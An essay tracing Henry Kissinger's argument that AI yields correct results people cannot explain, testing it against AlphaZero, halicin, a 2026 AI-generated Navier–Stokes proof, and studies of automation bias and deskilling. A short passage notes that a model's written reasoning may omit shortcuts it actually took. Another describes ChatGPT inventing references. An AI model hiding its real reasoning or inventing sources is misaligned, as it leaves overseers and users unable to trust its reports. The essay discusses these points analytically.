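# Henry Kissinger's argument that AI strains human reason, knowledge and identity

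## Kissinger's argument and how it changed, 2018 to 2024

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and historian who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser and secretary of state. He began publishing on artificial intelligence in 2018 and continued until his death in November 2023. He argued that AI programs reach correct conclusions that people cannot explain. In his view, a society that depends on such conclusions may stop relying on human reason, its main means of making sense of the world since the 18th century, and its members may have to reconsider their own role. He made this case in essays, interviews and two co-written books, the second published a year after he died.

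Kissinger's argument depends on several terms. The Enlightenment was the European movement of the 17th and 18th centuries that replaced religious authority with human reason, open to public testing, as the basis of knowledge. Kissinger also called the era it began the Age of Reason. Opacity means that people can see a system's inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. In self-play, a program given only the rules of a game learns by playing against itself, so its moves may have no human reasoning behind them. Kissinger separated knowledge, which is having a correct result, from understanding, which is being able to say why it is correct. A driver, for example, can know that turning the key starts the car without being able to say why.

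### How he came to the subject

Kissinger's undergraduate thesis at Harvard, *The Meaning of History* (1950), was on the philosophy of history. It covered Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee, who wrote about the rise and decline of civilizations, and the philosopher Immanuel Kant. When an interviewer for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021) asked why an elder statesman should care about AI, Kissinger began with his thesis. He said he was fascinated by the thought of a new period of human consciousness, at least as different from the present one as the Enlightenment was from the Middle Ages, and not much by the technology itself.

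Kissinger had already quarrelled with the technology industry over search engines. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, invited him to speak at the company, and Kissinger told his hosts that he considered Google a threat to civilization. He worried that one firm could supply the public's information and adjust it to what the public wanted or found plausible.

Kissinger became interested in AI through a conference talk. In The Atlantic's *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), he recalled that he was about to skip the session when the opening made him stay. The speaker described a program that had learned Go, a board game more complex than chess, by playing countless games against itself. Kissinger told the story slightly differently in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), where he said he was trying to avoid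 the lecture and Schmidt stood in the doorway and urged him back in.

The date of the talk is uncertain. The 2018 essay places it "three years ago", which points to 2015, while TIME and Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, place it at the 2016 Bilderberg meeting, an annual private conference of Europeans and North Americans. The earlier year fits better. Kissinger remembered a program that would soon challenge the champions, but AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, three months before that year's meeting. The 2016 agenda lists "technological innovation" but not AI (Bilderberg Meetings, 2016). For 2015, DW listed artificial intelligence among the topics, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* listed both Kissinger and Schmidt as guests.

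Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. He and Kissinger later brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year.

### The argument step by step

Kissinger never set out the whole case in order. Most of it comes from the 2018 essay and from The Wall Street Journal's *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, which he wrote with Schmidt and Huttenlocher in 2023. Put together, it runs like this:

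1. Printing let reason replace faith. The press of the 15th century allowed the search for empirical knowledge to push aside church doctrine, and individual insight and science became the standard of truth.
2. Enlightenment knowledge advanced step by step, "with each step testable and teachable". People trusted a result because others had tested the route to it.
3. AI starts at the other end, with the result. A model distills more material than any person could hold and returns an answer, and nobody can retrace how it got there.
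4. Knowledge therefore grows without understanding. For three centuries the two had moved together, so that each new finding either came with an explanation or sent someone looking for one.
5. Societies may then lose the power to interpret the world they live in "in terms that are meaningful to them".
6. People therefore need a new philosophy to guide the technology, and no one has written it.

The argument is weak where it moves from unexplained results to a society that can no longer interpret its world, because people have always used things they could not explain. TIME's interviewer put this to Kissinger and Schmidt, pointing out that the first users of electric light did not understand why it came on when they turned the switch, and neither man really answered. The 2023 essay suggests an answer, though. Somebody understood how the light switch worked, but with generative AI, the three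 authors wrote, even the inventors do not know all that their systems can do, so a puzzled user has no expert to ask. Steps 4 and 5 both depend on this claim, so it matters a good deal how far it was true then and whether it is still true.

### From the first essay to the last book

Kissinger wrote the 2018 essay alone and said he lacked technical competence. He raised three concerns. First, an AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context. The makers of the chatbot Tay wanted it to converse in the friendly manner of a 19-year-old girl, but it produced racist and sexist replies. Second, an AI may do what its makers intended but change human thinking and values in the process. Kissinger wrote that Go players had played both to win and to learn strategies they might use elsewhere in life, whereas the machine plays only to win. Third, an AI may reach its goal but be unable to explain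 its reasons. The essay's title reflects this last concern, which led him to ask what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses humans' power to explain.

Several paragraphs of the essay continue his complaint against Google by criticizing the internet. He wrote that users retrieve information but seldom ask what it means, and that "truth becomes relative", a phrase he later repeated to TIME about search. He saw AI as a more severe form of a decline already under way. The later texts mostly leave this out, so they make AI look like a more complete break with the past than he first thought it was.

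Kissinger wrote *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, 2019) with Schmidt and Huttenlocher, and its tone was calmer. They said people should not ascribe human qualities to AI. They compared it with the oracle at Delphi, which gave cryptic messages and left human beings to interpret them. They now saw the revolution in the "growing transfer of judgment" from people to machines. They also added some practical proposals: programming digital assistants to refuse philosophical questions, requiring a human being in high-stakes work such as reading X-rays, auditing AI systems, and founding a field of AI ethics on the model of bioethics. The three admitted that they were not equally optimistic.

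*The Age of AI*, by the same three authors with Schuyler Schouten, followed in November 2021. It added a longer history and the question of identity. According to Hemphill's review, the second chapter runs from classical Greece and Rome to Kant, who held that the mind filters and structures everything people know, so they cannot directly know reality as it is in itself. The chapter then turns to Ludwig Wittgenstein, the 20th-century philosopher who looked for knowledge in similarities across phenomena. The authors saw his idea at work in machine learning, which finds patterns of likeness in large sets of data. Pairing the two philosophers helps their argument, because if the human mind has always shaped the reality it knows, a mind of another kind might pick out aspects of reality that people miss. The last chapter gives humanity three options: confine AI, work with it as a partner or defer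 to it.

*The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, a Wall Street Journal essay from the same period by the three authors, contains the shortest version of the identity question. They wrote that the Age of Reason took "I think, therefore I am" as its maxim, and asked, "if AI 'thinks,' what are we?"

Kissinger co-wrote five of the six texts, so the two interviews from 2021 are the best check on what he himself believed, and they match the joint work closely. He told TIME that in the world he grew up in, each piece of evidence supported the other, whereas with AI you get "a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt gave the antibiotic halicin, which MIT researchers had found with the help of AI, as an example of good news, and Kissinger broke in, "But they didn't know why." He did not know, though, whether people would be better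 off if no one had invented AI. His "deepest concern" was that easy answers would tempt people to hand over the final conceptual thinking, and that they would lose the stubbornness that had kept earlier scientists working on a problem for years, through improbable-looking alternatives.

The Wall Street Journal essay on ChatGPT appeared three months after the system's release in November 2022. It contains the plainest statement of the distinction between knowledge and understanding, which had run through all of Kissinger's writing on AI since 2018, and it raises the prospect of a third way of knowing the world, "neither human reason nor faith". Yet ChatGPT was an awkward example for this argument. AlphaGo won its games, so anyone who doubted its moves could look at the score. When Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on his thoughts on technology, it returned one real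 title with the wrong date and five invented ones. Such a system gives answers that may not be knowledge, and users cannot always tell which ones. The essay discusses this problem at length as overconfidence and misinformation, but in its central sentence AI still furthers "human knowledge but not human understanding". Up to 2021 Kissinger had been asking why the machine was right, and from 2023 he also had to ask whether it was right.

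*Genesis*, the last of the texts, appeared in November 2024. Its title page credits Kissinger, Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, "with Eleanor Runde", who had done research for the ChatGPT essay (Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt, 2024). Schmidt and Mundie finished the manuscript after Kissinger's death and wrote that he had asked them to. It is hard to say how much of the book is his. In the foreword, the historian Niall Ferguson, Kissinger's biographer, says he hears the two technologists in its optimism and Kissinger in its warnings. Ferguson knew Kissinger's prose well, but he was judging by style.

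One of the warnings Ferguson picks out dates back to 2018. The warning is that AI reaches new and correct findings by non-human methods, which unsettles both a five-century commitment to scientific method and the human claim to be alone in grasping reality. This might bring on a "premodern acceptance of unexplained authority", a phrase quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis*, and so a kind of dark enlightenment. The reviewer called the book "warmed-over", which is fair on this point. The newer material is a definition of human dignity and a section on coevolution, the idea that people might alter their own biology to keep pace with machines.

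### Where the texts disagree

In 2018 Kissinger wrote that automation deals with means, while AI deals with ends and "establishes its own objectives". A year later he and his co-authors wrote that AI "does not have independently developed intent or goals". The later statement is the accurate one for the programs he had in mind. People gave AlphaGo the goal of winning, and it worked out how. Kissinger's 2018 claim also seems inconsistent with his description, a few paragraphs later in the same essay, of AI as knowing "only one purpose: to win".

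The bolder claim returned as a forecast. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger spoke of entities that think autonomously toward goals nobody can predict, and Schmidt guessed that in fifteen years or so computers would begin to set their own objective function, the quantity a program tries to maximize. Kissinger and his coauthors had called AI "neither malicious nor kind" in 2019, but in 2023 they asked what would happen if an element of malice emerged in it. These changes barely weaken the main argument, because even a program with no aims of its own, such as one that predicts the shapes of proteins, opens the same gap between knowledge and understanding.

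Kissinger's view of whether machines think also changed, though this has been less noticed. In 2018 he was firm that they do not. He described what they do as "unprecedented memorization and computation", and saw the danger in treating a mathematical process as if it were a thought process. By 2021 he was writing that AI was "coming to perceive aspects of the world", and by 2023 that people faced a collaboration with "a different kind of reasoning". On the early view, people are mistaking a calculator for a thinker, and could in principle stop. The later view is that they have met another reasoner, which will still be there however clearly they think about machines, and only this view gives full force to the question "what are we?"

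The historical scheme also changed. In 2018 Kissinger listed four ways in which civilizations had explained the world: religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. The 2023 ChatGPT essay lists only faith and reason, which makes the arrival of AI as a third more dramatic. On the 2018 list, AI would be the fifth, and reason had already given way to history, and history to ideology. Historical and ideological explanations could still be counted as products of reason, since their defenders argued for them in public, but the 2023 essay rules this out at least for ideology. It cites the mass movements of the 20th century as cases of obedience to an authority whose reasoning was largely inaccessible to its subjects. By Kissinger's own account, then, people submitted to unexplained authority during the Age of Reason, before AI.

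Kissinger's emphasis also moved between 2018 and 2023. His 2018 essay was titled "How the Enlightenment Ends", though editors often choose titles, so the title alone is limited evidence of his view. In 2023 he and his co-authors wrote that AI joined to human reason stands to discover more than human reason alone. The two statements are compatible, because a society could discover more than ever and be able to explain less of it. Reason would then lose its primacy, the word they used in 2021. When the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations reminded Kissinger of the end of the Enlightenment and asked whether AI was a force for good or a cause for worry, he said "It's both", and later in the session he compared its impact to that of the Enlightenment.

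### The missing philosophy

Every version of the argument ends with a call for a philosophy that would tell people what the new technology is for. Kissinger supported this call with differing accounts of history. In 2018 he wrote that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights that a new technology then spread, while the present age has a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". In the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* (2019), he similarly said that philosophers and religious leaders used to put forward concepts that science would implement, and that AI could reverse the order. He told TIME, however, that Galileo and his successors had to test their thinking against a prevailing philosophy based on faith. In this account the old philosophy was a useful obstacle, and today's technologists, who face none, "can run wild". Both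 accounts describe a past with a philosophy that the present lacks, but they leave open whether AI needs a philosophy that leads it or one that resists it.

His practical proposal, in the 2018 essay, was a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" to help develop a national vision. In the 2021 Wall Street Journal essay, this became a commission administered by the government and staffed by thinkers from many fields. *The Age of AI*, as Hemphill summarizes it, gave the commission the jobs of keeping the United States intellectually and strategically competitive and raising awareness of AI's effects on culture. Kissinger's model was the early nuclear age, when professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech met on Saturday afternoons and came up with the idea of arms control.

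Congress had already set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. It produced a 756-page report, and by Schmidt's count roughly half its recommendations went into the annual defense bill. He described them as proposals for more research and closer work with allies. Kissinger had spoken at one of the commission's conferences in 2019, but at an event in December 2021, after the report was out, he was still asking for a national group of leading people to take up the questions he cared about. When an audience member there asked how the United States could advance democratic values in AI, Kissinger said he did not yet know how to approach the subject and guessed that even the start of an answer might be two years away.

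## Do machine conclusions outrun human explanation?

Kissinger's argument rests on one factual claim, that AI gives people correct results they cannot explain. In its strong form, the claim is that even experts cannot explain them. If that is true, and machines produce these results faster than people can work out the reasons afterwards, the gap between knowledge and understanding will keep widening.

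People can ask why a program returned a particular answer, or why the answer is correct, and they may be able to answer one question without the other. A chemist might not know why a neural network gave a molecule a high score and still know how that molecule kills bacteria. Kissinger's definition of understanding concerns why the result is correct, but his evidence was often that people could not follow the program. He was right about the programs. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) explains that the developers of a machine-learning system choose its architecture, its learning procedure and what it learns from, but do not set the parameters, the numerical values that determine what it does. Even someone who has all those numbers can seldom say how a given input leads to a given output.

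In their 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher also made a bolder argument from physics. They wrote that according to quantum theory, observation creates reality and nothing has a fixed state before measurement. They reasoned that if machine observations can fix reality too, AI systems may change the fabric of reality faster because they observe at superhuman speed. The argument fails, first because the idea that observation creates reality is only one disputed interpretation of quantum theory. Physicists ordinarily treat a measurement as an interaction with an apparatus, which needs no intelligence, and an observer cannot choose the outcome. Detectors were also recording particles faster than any person could long before modern AI.

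A real experiment with AI and quantum measurement shows how far the essay overreached. In *Observing Schrödinger's Cat with Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and You (2023) trained a language model on measurements of a "cat state", a quantum state that combines two opposite conditions. A classical picture of the cat emerged in the model, which they attributed to a bottleneck in the information it could handle. But the model learned from completed measurements, so it could not have influenced their results.

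### AlphaZero and Go

Kissinger and his co-authors used AlphaZero as evidence in 2019 and 2021. The program started with only the rules of chess, trained by self-play for less than 24 hours and became the strongest player in the world. Experts found its moves counterintuitive or simply wrong. In The Atlantic in 2019, the three authors noted that chess experts were studying those moves, hoping to use them, but expected that nearly all comparable discoveries by AI would "leave us struggling to understand".

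Researchers have since tested whether top players can learn from AlphaZero. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the program's internal activity for patterns that represented chess concepts. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and if it contained something absent from human games. They then chose positions that illustrated each concept and set them as puzzles for four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. After the players studied AlphaZero's solutions, their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues (2025) describe the study as a preliminary proof of concept, and a sample of four players can support little more than that.

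The result counts against Kissinger's argument, but less than it first seems to. The grandmasters learned from puzzles paired with solutions, so they could pick up a skill without anyone stating the reason for a move. A player who finds the right move in a new position has clearly grasped something, but Kissinger's test of understanding was being able to explain why.

Some of what such programs learn matches human knowledge. The Decoder reported on earlier research in which AlphaZero, without ever seeing a human game, learned the value of the pieces and then, in a short burst, basic opening knowledge. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that this overlap was limited in a different chess network of grandmaster strength. The network's early layers encoded human ideas such as control of the center with up to 85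 percent accuracy, but the figure fell to 50–65 percent in the deeper layers, which account for its better play.

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017, according to Scientific American. Players also introduced new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves had contributed less to good play than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes another study, of nearly 750,000 moves, in which professionals made better decisions when they followed strategies that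 an AI program suggested.

Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge how good each human move was, so a professional who memorizes the program's openings will score well even without knowing why they are strong. People have clearly absorbed some of the machine's knowledge, but these scores cannot distinguish players who understood it from those who copied it.

### Halicin

Kissinger's medical example is much weaker. At the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2021, Schmidt described the discovery of the antibiotic halicin as a search through 100 million compounds. He said the researchers built one network to generate candidates and another to grade them by how much they differed from existing antibiotics. Kissinger added that the researchers did not know why it worked and could not have constructed the drug without AI.

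*A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the paper that announced halicin, describes a more modest search. The researchers first tested 2,560 molecules in the laboratory to see which ones stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. They trained a network on the results and used it to rank 6,111 compounds that other researchers were already investigating as medicines. They tested 99 of the top-ranked compounds, and 51 worked. From those they picked halicin, because its structure differed from the molecules in the training set and because they expected it to have low toxicity. Chemists had made halicin years earlier, and researchers had been studying it as a treatment for diabetes. The search of more than 107 million molecules came later and yielded eight other antibacterial compounds.

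In their 2021 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger and his co-authors had made AI sound even more indispensable. They quoted the researchers as saying that halicin would have been "prohibitively expensive" to discover without AI, and said this meant impossible. MIT News had used a similar phrase, "prohibitively costly", about methods of screening for antibiotics in general. An ordinary screen could have found halicin, because the library that contained it was less than two and a half times the size of the set that Stokes and colleagues had already tested in the lab.

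The researchers also had a good idea why halicin worked. The network had no information about how any molecule killed bacteria, so they investigated the mechanism themselves and reported their findings in the same paper. For 30 days they tried to breed *E. coli* that resisted halicin, hoping that the mutations would point to the drug's target, but no resistant bacteria emerged. They then looked at which genes became more or less active when the bacteria were exposed to halicin. The pattern suggested that the drug disrupted the proton motive force, an electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria need to survive.

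Further tests supported the idea. Halicin was weaker in more alkaline surroundings, and a fluorescent dye that responds to the gradient changed as the researchers expected. Halicin also made tetracycline less effective, an antibiotic whose entry into the cell depends on the difference in acidity across the membrane. It strengthened kanamycin, which relies on the electrical part of the gradient. Stokes and colleagues concluded that halicin wipes out the difference in acidity. They were less sure how it does so, and suggested that it may first bind to iron. These results were published in February 2020, almost two years before Kissinger said that the researchers didn't know why.

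They knew much less about why the network had ranked halicin so highly. Later researchers have made some progress on such questions. A 2026 review, *Addressing antimicrobial resistance*, describes how a team from MIT and Harvard trained networks on 39,312 compounds, applied them to about 12 million others and identified the chemical substructures that were associated with antibiotic activity. A chemist can learn from this which part of a molecule the prediction depends on, but not what that part does to a bacterium.

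Halicin also fits badly with Kissinger's contrast between an Enlightenment science that proceeds step by step and an AI that starts with the result. As Stokes and colleagues recall, scientists found most of the older classes of antibiotics by screening soil microbes for substances that stopped bacteria from growing. They too had the result first and looked for the explanation afterwards. In *The age of AI-ism*, a review of *The Age of AI*, Heimann gives people all the credit for halicin and AlphaZero, since no one credits a microscope with a discovery. That fairly credits the chemists' share of the work, but unlike a microscope, which lets its user see the bacterium, the network gave the chemists a score without reasons.

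### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The best example for Kissinger's claim came in 2026 from mathematics, where the claim should be least likely to hold because a proof is supposed to show anyone who follows it why the theorem is true. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, and the proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It runs to 166 pages, with 616,000 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When the mathematician Alexander Gamburd wrote *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) soon afterwards, nobody had publicly said that they had read the whole text.

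Kissinger and his co-authors described the steps of Enlightenment knowledge as both "testable and teachable", but a formal proof can be testable without being teachable. A computer can test every step of OpenAI's proof, so a mathematician who trusts the checking program and has confirmed that the Lean version states the intended theorem has excellent grounds for believing it. Teaching the proof also requires knowing which few ideas make it work, and a list of verified steps does not identify them. Gamburd quotes the French mathematician Henri Poincaré as saying that to understand a theory, it is not enough to know that no obstacle blocks the route.

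Tristan Buckmaster of New York's Courant Institute and Levent Alpöge had spent a year on the same problem, also using AI and a body of Lean code. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, in half an hour on the telephone. Using AI therefore does not by itself make a proof unteachable. Buckmaster understood the ideas well enough to explain them, but nobody yet understood OpenAI's proof that well.

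People may well come to understand OpenAI's proof too. Gamburd thinks they can presumably read it, and its strategy grew out of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing solutions of this kind with pencil and paper for simpler equations. The machine's own summary also gives a picture of what happens, in which a vortex spirals inward and becomes more and more elongated. A few weeks is also a short time to digest 166 pages of difficult mathematics, even if a person had written them.

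Gamburd nevertheless sees a break in history, and describes it much as Kissinger would have. For three centuries, Gamburd argues, at least one mathematician understood each result that mathematics certified, apart from a handful of contested cases, but now nothing limits the gap between certification and understanding. The best-known contested case is the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand configurations. Haken remarked that the machine could print the full proof, perhaps on 30,000 pages, but asked who wanted to see it. People understood the strategy and took the cases on trust, so mathematicians had already accepted some separation between verifying a result and explaining it half a century ago.

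Gamburd worries most about another kind of proof, one so long and tangled that nobody could follow it in a lifetime. Gamburd expects AI to produce such proofs before long because developers train it with rewards from a proof checker, which accepts a hideous proof as readily as a clear one. This is a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, and developers could change it if they were willing to pay for human judgments of clarity.

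The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed the AlphaZero Test to find out how far machines can go without human ideas. A program receives the statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, a deep result in number theory, and must determine whether it is true without any outside data or theory. Sarnak expects the program to fail, because the known proof depends on large theories that people built to understand the subject. If it succeeded, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. OpenAI's agents drew on a human research program, so their proof does not meet the conditions of the test.

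### Whether people can catch up

A gap in understanding is less serious if people can close it with effort. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish opacity in practice, where users lack the skill or time to examine a system, from opacity in principle, where no human is in a position to understand it. They hold that virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large data sets are opaque in both ways. Yet one of their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle is that people may not "yet" know the mathematics or natural laws behind it, and people can learn those.

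Zednik makes a similar point about "essential" opacity, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term for cases in which a person cannot possibly know all the relevant elements of a process. What a person can possibly know depends on time, money and computing power, so better tools can let people understand more systems. OpenAI's proof seems to be opaque only in practice, since one person reading a line a minute for 40 hours a week could get through the Lean code in about five years. No reader could understand the proofs that Gamburd fears, however much time they spent.

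Interpretability research, the main effort to explain how the programs work, tries to work out what a neural network is doing internally, but its results are partial. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that world champions could use, while Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts fade in the layers that matter most. Wood and Rebera still wrote in 2026 that neither users nor developers can reliably understand how systems built on deep neural networks work. Kissinger and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that the inventors of generative AI did not know all that it could do, which remains true.

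In 2019 the three authors wrote that AI struggled to explain how it reached its solutions, but many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language. That reasoning would largely answer Kissinger if it were complete. A model could, however, take a shortcut and leave it out, so a reader could understand the written reasoning and still not learn what the model had done.

### Whether people need an explanation

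Some philosophers accept that computers are opaque but deny that this undermines knowledge. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a form of reliabilism, the view that a reliable process justifies the beliefs it produces, whether or not anyone can explain the process. They write about computer simulations, which involve far more steps than a person could inspect. If scientists had to check every step, they would not be justified in believing the results of most of their simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore look for evidence outside the computation. Scientists can verify the code, validate the model, check whether a result survives changes in the set-up, consult the record of successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge.

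This deals well with the third way of knowing that Kissinger and his co-authors foresaw, "neither human reason nor faith". Someone who trusts AlphaZero because it wins, or halicin because it kills bacteria in a dish, is drawing an ordinary conclusion from evidence. It also makes AI look less new, because on Durán and Formanek's account scientists already relied on simulations that no one could survey.

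But reliabilism is a theory of when to believe a result, and a machine could be perfectly reliable without anyone being able to explain why its results were correct. Reliabilism also requires outside evidence that the machine is reliable. A Go program can provide this by playing thousands of games to a finish, but a program that advises a government in a diplomatic crisis has few comparable cases behind it, and nobody can rerun the crisis to see whether other advice would have worked better.

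Another reply is that critics ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. Müller (2021), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, presents this objection directly before Kissinger's worry about democracies relying on machines that cannot explain their decisions, without choosing between them.

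Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the objection into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise does look doubtful. If the reasons behind both judges' and algorithms' decisions are hidden, people can reasonably want more transparency from both. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further by defending the double standard and describing two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people.

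The dispute is mainly about decisions, such as whether to grant someone bail or a loan, whereas Kissinger's favorite cases were discoveries. Scientists have never had to explain how an idea came to them. A mathematician may get one in a dream, as long as others can learn the proof that follows. By that standard, it is unfair to hold a network's inscrutable workings against it, but fair to ask for an account of why its result is correct, as the mathematician provides. Stokes and colleagues worked out such an account for halicin through laboratory experiments. When Gamburd wrote, nobody had publicly done so for OpenAI's proof.

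## Will people stop judging for themselves?

Explanations help only people who ask for them, and Kissinger feared that many would stop asking. In their 2023 essay for The Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that even fully interpretable and accurate models would pose problems "inherent in human conduct". Their examples included students cheating and people losing the ability to think critically.

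### From fluent answers to obedience

ChatGPT's answers came without sources or an identifiable author, so readers could not look up where a statement came from or guess at its slant as they would with a writer whose politics they knew. The answers were also quick, articulate and free of any obvious motive. Kissinger and his two co-authors thought all this encouraged "unquestioning acceptance". They connected it with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when there is reason to doubt it. Much simpler programs already had this effect, and the authors expected it to be stronger when a machine writes in an authoritative tone.

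People who accept AI's answers come to rely on them, and the abilities they stop using may weaken. Kissinger and his co-authors named critical thinking, writing and design among these abilities. They worried about future leaders who could not tell their own intuitions from what they had absorbed mechanically. Such people would find it hard to question AI, and the authors asked whether humans could learn quickly enough "to challenge rather than obey". Eventually, an "unknowable and apparently omniscient instrument" might revive mystic religiosity and group obedience across a whole society.

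The first step has partly changed since 2023, because many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources. But these links help only readers who open them, so the later steps could still follow.

### The third way of knowing

Right after the passage on obedience, the authors wrote that their third way of knowing "may emerge", but they did not define it. They presumably meant that people would accept a conclusion because a machine had reached it, without understanding the reasons for it or holding any religious belief about where it came from.

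People already do something similar when they trust experts. Most patients who take a drug on a doctor's advice could not explain how it works. But the doctor can give reasons, a second doctor can dispute them, and the patient can hold someone responsible if the advice was careless. With an opaque program, the patient may have no such expert to ask.

This difference may have little effect on how people behave. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

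The comparison with faith is harder to settle. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, a sympathetic reading of the essay, concludes that knowledge is again becoming something humans cannot know, though it now belongs to "an inhuman and transhuman intelligence" instead of God. That describes someone who would believe the machine whatever it said, but not someone who would drop a program after too many errors, since a record of success is evidence, as reliabilists point out. So the third way seems to cover both people who check the record, and are still reasoning, if indirectly, and people who do not check it, and have something close to faith.

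In *Genesis*, Kissinger and colleagues lean toward the view that people will accept AI's answers on faith. They warn of "information without explanation" and a "premodern" acceptance of authority. The word "premodern" suggests a return to something old, which is at odds with the claim that AI brings a new way of knowing. Still, a society would be in an unfamiliar position if it took most of its knowledge from machines and had few people left who could judge their performance. Whether that could happen depends on the earlier steps, which researchers have begun to test.

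### Do people accept wrong answers?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants, who could consult a chatbot if they wished. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90 percent of the time and wrong advice about 80 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Participants without help were right about 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 71 percent when the chatbot was right and fell to roughly 31 percent when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

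The 80 percent figure applies only to people who chose to ask the AI, and they may have been the least sure of their own answers. It is still good evidence for the link between fluent answers and acceptance. Shaw and Nave also treat AI as a third mode of cognition alongside intuition and deliberation (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). The idea resembles Kissinger's third way, but it is a theory of how people reach a belief, and Kissinger also asked what entitles them to hold it.

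Expertise gives some protection against bad advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82 to 46 percent. Systems in clinical use make far fewer errors, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice but doesn't measure how often it misleads them at work.

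Doctors can also defer too little to AI. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Nobody measured why physicians with access didn't match that score, but the researchers suggested that some dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression. The 2023 essay focuses on people who defer too much and contains little about this problem.

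### Do skills fade?

In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The best-known evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths, which their doctors then used in some examinations and not in others (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025; reviewed in Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in all. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent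 of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

Zhou is rightly cautious about the result. The study was observational, the patients before and after differed in several ways, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

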